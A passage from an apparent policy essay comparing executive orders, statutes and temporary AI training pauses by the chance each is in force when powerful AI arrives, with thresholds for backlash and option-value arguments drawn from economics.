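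That tie depends heavily on the repeal rate. A rate of 0.35 gives an order about a 30 per cent chance of being repealed in its first year, which suits a disputed measure like Biden's AI order. Most orders last far longer. Later presidents revoke them at an average rate of about 0.03 a year, and at that rate an order would score 81 per cent with a five-year median wait and beat the statute at every wait in the table. Repeals also cluster when the presidency changes hands. For a statute, t should run until companies must obey it, and the detailed rules can take years. If t were four years instead of two, the statute's score with a five-year median wait would fall from 28 to 21 per cent.

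An official who cannot decide between forecasts should average the options' scores under each forecast, not the forecast dates. Suppose she thinks medians of two and twenty years equally plausible. Averaging the dates gives eleven years, at which the statute scores 25 per cent and the order 15. Averaging the scores instead gives the order 29 per cent and the statute 20, because the order does so much better if AI comes soon. The combination scores 40 per cent.

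### A temporary order as a bridge to law

The combination does best in every row because the order covers the two years in which the statute cannot help. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a detailed proposal of this kind. The government would first impose a temporary pause as a "stopgap", for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. Inspectors would then only have to check that nobody was training models.

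The better rules that followed might require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. Another option would let them use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Eventually, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company posed, and the government would set a limit. The group thinks this last system would be the best but also the easiest for a hostile government to abuse, because a risk estimate can single out one company, whereas a pause affects them all equally. If so, a crude measure has an advantage when an official acts alone. The group also claims that the US government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation, though it has no statute written for the purpose.

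A temporary order can also make the statute less likely. Companies and voters may turn against any further rules, or legislators may feel less urgency because the president seems to have dealt with the problem. The formula gives the size at which this effect would cancel the order's benefit.

With a five-year median, the temporary order adds 17 percentage points, and each ten-point fall in the statute's chance of passing subtracts between five and six. The combination therefore stops being worthwhile if backlash reduces that chance from 50 per cent to below about 20. With a twenty-year median, the order adds less than five points, and a fall to 38 per cent would cancel them. With a median of about three years or less, the order would be worth signing even if it made the statute impossible.

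These thresholds are more useful than a guess at the size of the backlash, which nobody can measure beforehand. An official who expects AI within three years has little reason to hold back an order to protect a bill. One who expects it in the 2040s should forgo an order that would reduce support for the bill even modestly. The order could also help the bill by showing legislators which of its provisions work.

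### Harm, weak rules and measures that delay AI

The formula counts a measure as a success if it is in force on the day powerful AI arrives, whatever it does before then. Lutnick's June order would have counted as a success if powerful AI had arrived that week, even though it took tools away from American defenders.

The calculation can easily be extended to include such harm. Dividing a measure's score by L gives the average number of years it will be in force before powerful AI arrives. With a twenty-year median, that is 2.6 years for the order and 5.5 for the statute. The ratio of years to score is the same for both, so if each does equal harm per year, the harm cannot change which is better. But either is worth having only if protection on the day powerful AI arrives outweighs about three years of the harm with a two-year median, or about 29 years with a twenty-year median. Abuse of power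 is harder to include, because it may not end when the measure does.

A law could also be in force and do very little because of its design. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline. If the statute is better designed than the order, the official can multiply each score by how effective the measure would be. With a two-year median, the order still scores higher unless it is less than about 45 per cent as effective as the statute.

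The formula fails completely for a measure that delays AI itself. A perfect ban on training would score zero, because powerful AI could not arrive while the ban was in force. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan of this type, whose benefit is the extra time gained when American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A halt can be valued by its effect on the statute that follows. If the halt lasted from the order's start until the two-year mark, it would raise the statute's score with a two-year median from 22 to 42 per cent. This assumes that development resumes where it stopped. But companies could use the halt to prepare training data and make their models run more efficiently, then catch up quickly, so the real gain would be smaller.

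### The value of keeping options open

The formula also ignores what an official learns by waiting, a subject economists have studied for fifty years. In a 1974 article, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a developer wants to build on. Building cannot be undone, but land left alone can still be built on later. If people will later know more about what the land is worth, preserving it now has extra value, even for someone who does not mind risk.

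Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The firm should wait, although building today would be profitable.

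Opponents of early AI rules can also use this argument, because rules are hard to undo too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. It points out that governments predict technology badly. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. In the formula, building the capacity to regulate would shorten t without committing governments to a particular policy.

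Yet Arrow and Fisher's argument can also support acting first, because a leak of model weights is irreversible too. An official who waits keeps her choice of rules but may lose the chance to prevent a leak. Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive response could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and the dangers are becoming visible. They wrote in April, before the Hugging Face attack and METR's report. They also say capable institutions take years to build, so if the AI Futures forecast is right, preparation that began this year will not be finished in time.

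A revocable order closes off fewer choices than a statute or an uncontrolled release. The formula counts every repeal as a loss, but an official who cancels an order because the danger turned out to be small benefits from having kept that option. A short-lived order is therefore useful for keeping options open, provided that it ends because of evidence rather than a change of party. The Institute for Progress applies the same idea to diplomacy. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement on automated AI research before either country has decided to make one.

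Companies' views on who should make these choices are closer to the case for a statute. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not by any one laboratory. The company also wants institutions that can evaluate frontier models. Neither proposal covers what an official should do until those institutions exist.

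The next two years should show whether the fastest forecasts are right. The AI Futures forecast will largely succeed or fail by the end of 2027, and Zvi would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development down. An order that expired at the end of 2028 would cover this period. Legislators would have to draft the permanent law while the order was in force, because if they waited until it expired and then took two years, the law would not take effect until about the end of 2030.
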